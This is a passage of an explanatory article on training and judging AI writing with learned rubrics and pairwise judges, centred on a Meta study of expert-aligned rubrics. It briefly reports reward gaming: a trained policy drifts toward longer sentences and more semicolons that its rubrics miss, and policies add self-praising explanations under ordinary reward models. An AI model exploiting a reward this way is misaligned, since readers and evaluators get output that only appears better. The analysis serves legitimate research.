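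Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 each served as writer and as judge. Depending on the combination, the judge preferred the model's section to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. It did not prefer the original in all the remaining cases, because some verdicts changed with the order of the two sections. The two percentages are consistent with 33 and 44 out of 52, the number of sections in the team's test set, which came from only 13 papers.

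Rubrics made the result worse. When GPT-5.6 designed the instructions for writing the rubrics, the model's section scored higher every time. Such rubrics tend to list the claims, methods and results that a section should convey, so an introduction that packs in the whole paper scores higher than one whose author deliberately left things out. RubricHub's medical rubrics similarly reward long answers.

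Future of Being Human's *Publish or Perish* describes a similar experience with a newer model. An academic with nearly 40 years' experience edited a paper written by Claude Fable 5 line by line because he found its prose jarring. Fable 5 and nearly all the other models he asked rated his version as clearly worse. The example covers only one paper, and he was judging his own edits.

### Searching for criteria that favour the original

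The team's method, expert-aligned rubrics, improves the instructions for writing rubrics:

1. Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, follows the instructions and writes four to six weighted criteria for the missing section. It sees the rest of the paper but not the original section.
2. Muse Spark also writes its own version of the section, then scores both versions from 0 to 10 on each criterion.
3. Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI, reads the scores and the judge's one-line reasons, and rewrites the instructions to widen the gap between the original and the model's text.
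4. After several rounds, the team keeps the instructions with the largest gap.

A version's final score is the weighted average of its criterion scores, multiplied by a length factor. This factor is 1 for texts between 88% and 115% of the original's length and falls to 0 over the next 20 percentage points on either side.

Kimi worked from eight papers, and the team checked the results on five others. On those five, the gap went from −4.2 to +2.76 by the fifth of seven rounds. The average score of the experts' originals rose from 3.4 to 5.0, still only half marks, while Muse Spark's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. About three quarters of the change therefore came from marking the model down.

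The winning instructions give 35–40% of the weight to "scope discipline", which means leaving out anything that belongs in another section. One minor stray detail limits the score for that criterion to 5 points, and a list of results limits it to 2. An abstract may not describe methods or give exact figures.

The judge still has to be good enough to apply these criteria. On stories and Wikipedia articles, Qwen3.5-27B scored the model's text above the human text even with the improved rubrics, while three stronger judges scored the human text higher.

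### Training a writer against the rubrics

The team trained Qwen3.5-27B using GRPO, with 16 rollouts per prompt and a much larger Qwen model as the judge. The prompts came from 561 papers with one section missing. After a first round of training, the team searched for new rubrics that separated the experts' writing from the trained model's, and trained again on both the old and new rubrics. It then made a third set of rubrics and used it only for testing.

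GPT-5.6 judged the final comparison. The scores are scaled so that the human originals get 10, and the overall score is the lowest of the three:

| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 8.5 |

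Li and colleagues report that their 27-billion-parameter model beats every frontier model on this test. But its lead over Claude Opus 5.5 comes from the first rubrics, which it trained on. On the third set, which it didn't train on, the two models tie. The gain over the untrained model is better supported, because it also appears on the third set.

Meta ran one round of training each on stories and Wikipedia sections. For stories, the model was given about 2,500 words of a novel and wrote the next 300 or so. Its score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 6.8, but this test used the same kind of rubrics as the training. On Wikipedia sections, its score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9.

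The team suspects that the training judge was too weak for Wikipedia. Another possible cause is that the model didn't know enough about the subjects. It got only the article's title and the section heading, the team had favoured less popular articles, and a rubric about good prose doesn't provide facts about an obscure subject.

### Quality or one style

The search rewards any criterion that scores the human text higher. Kimi was instructed to choose criteria that reflect real quality and to avoid superficial signs of human authorship, but the score gap doesn't measure whether it did. A rubric could widen the gap by describing habits that happen to be common in the 13 papers and rare in Muse Spark's writing.

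Li and colleagues tested the learned rubrics by sorting human papers by writing quality and comparing each group with GPT-5.6. The best papers outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points, the middle group by 0.95 and the weakest by 0.37, as one would expect if the rubrics measured quality. However, the only method they describe for rating papers is asking Muse Spark, which also chose the 13 "expert" papers as the highest-rated of 400. For stories, the selection relied on human judgment, since the novels used for the rubrics were by Nobel and Pulitzer winners.

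The second set of rubrics gives a reason for doubt, because it separated the experts from the once-trained model, which scored 7.0, but put untrained Qwen, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 all above the experts. Rubrics that measured good writing in general would be unlikely to do that. These seem to measure the faults of one particular model.

Some of the learned rules are also conventions that good papers break. Many respected abstracts describe a method and give exact results, and a model trained on these rubrics would learn to avoid both. Meta's own abstract describes two training methods, so it would probably lose points under these rubrics.

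Training also made the story model write longer sentences and use more semicolons, which its rubrics did not catch. Its sentences averaged 13.4 words before training and 27.1 after, compared with 17.1 in the novels. Semicolons rose from 0.15 to 1.44 per 100 words, compared with 0.91 in the novels. In a separate run, the team multiplied the rubric score by a measure of how closely 12 such features matched the original passage. Sentences in that run averaged 19.7 words, with 0.93 semicolons per 100 words, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2. The added measure explicitly rewards imitation, but it corrected a fault that readers might well have noticed.

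Human and model writing can also differ in ways unrelated to "AI slop", the popular name for poor machine-written text. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, notes that the term has no agreed definition. It cites a study in which people labelled texts as slop or not, and the kappa between pairs of labellers ranged from −0.15 to 0.29, so some pairs agreed less often than expected by chance. It also cites a study that found that the features separating AI text from human text don't necessarily predict which human texts readers accuse of being AI-written.

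### What human readers preferred

Jason Weston, one of the Meta researchers, announced the work on X on 29 September 2026, writing "Claim: we've solved the AI slop problem (!)". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), an article published the same day, pointed out that the human evidence consisted of 38 judgments, 18 of them by researchers reading sections of their own papers, and that nobody outside Meta had tested the method.

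In those 18 comparisons, the researchers didn't know which model had written each section, and they preferred the trained model 16 times. In 20 comparisons of stories, they preferred it 19 times. The later paper makes clear that the researchers judged the stories too, although Novaknown attributes those judgments to "blind readers".

The results are very unlikely to be due to chance, because if readers had no real preference, a split of 16 to 2 or better would come up less than once in a thousand tries. One weakness is that the readers had designed the method and knew the faults it was meant to remove, such as introductions that summarise the whole paper. Someone who knows these faults can often guess which version came from the trained model without seeing a label.

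Both tests also compared the trained model only with its untrained version. The paper reports no test in which people compared the trained model's sections with the human originals or with Claude Opus 5.5's, and no human test on Wikipedia articles. The results show that the people who trained this mid-sized model thought training improved it. Calling the problem "solved" would require independent readers to find the trained model's text about as good as the expert's.

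The paper's claims are more cautious than the post's. The paper calls the human tests small and preliminary, and reports that the sections the trained model wrote still had flaws.

Goel and colleagues showed with research plans that a larger test with outside readers is possible. Their experts preferred the trained model's plans overall but not for clarity, so readers can favour a rubric-trained text and still find it harder to read.

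### Comparing drafts with each other

Some researchers train on comparisons instead of basing the reward on written criteria. *UniCreative* (2026) makes the usual argument that a score like 8 out of 10 means little for a story without something to compare it with, while people find it more natural to choose the better of two stories. But the judges in Meta's first experiment compared pairs and mostly chose the model's text, which shows that a judge also has to learn what people prefer.

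In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained such a judge at Alibaba on people's choices between pairs of texts. For each new pair, the judge writes principles that suit the request, criticises both texts, and scores each from 0 to 10. They started with about 30,000 pairs and kept the roughly 10,000 that an older reward model scored as high in quality and clearly different. This probably removed labelling errors, but it also removed many close calls, which are common among the rollouts in a training group.

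The study's training method picks one rollout at random as the reference and compares the others with it. A rollout scores +1 if it beats the reference in every vote and −1 otherwise, and this score replaces GRPO's normalised advantage.

Suppose four drafts of a story rank A, B, C, D from best to worst. If B is the reference, A gets +1 and the rest get −1. If D is the reference, A, B and C all get +1. C's reward from a single draw therefore depends on luck, but the averages over all four possible references are +0.5 for A, 0 for B, −0.5 for C and −1 for D. These averages match the ranking without anyone having to define what a score of 7 means.

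Jia and colleagues report that training with ordinary reward models leads a policy to add long explanations of how well its text meets the request, and that their method is less prone to this. But the reference always comes from the policy, so comparisons won't penalize a bad habit that every draft shares.

*Writing-RL* (2025) compares each rollout with a high-quality reference text, which could expose a shared habit. It also places the rollout second, because judges tend to favour whichever text comes first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the first text about 60% of the time when Jia and colleagues used it to produce training examples for their judge.

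### A list of constraints for each request

In *ACE-RL*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) still use criteria but derive them from the user's request. They collected about 32,000 requests for long texts from WildChat. For each one, a large Qwen model listed an average of 5.48 stated and unstated requirements and estimated a suitable length. For a 3,000-word story about a struggling couple with an ending in the style of O. Henry, the list should include a surprising, ironic twist.

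The judge marks each constraint as fully met (1), partially met (0.5) or not met (0). The reward is the average of the mean mark and a length score, which is 1 near the target length and falls off exponentially beyond a set margin. A text of the right length that meets no constraint still gets 0.5, about the same as one that meets every constraint but is far too long or too short.

On WritingBench, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 57.0 before training, 70.3 after training with a general model judge, and 78.6 with the constraint lists. The gap was smaller for the newer Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 76.1 with the general judge and 79.9 with the lists. Half of the reward is for length, so the lists may not account for the whole gain.

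WritingBench also relies on a model's grading, and Meta's experiment is a reason for caution about that. Like WritingBench's criteria, the rubrics that always ranked the model's section above the expert's listed what a text should contain. A judge can confirm that a story ends with an ironic twist, but a predictable twist would meet that constraint as well as a good one.
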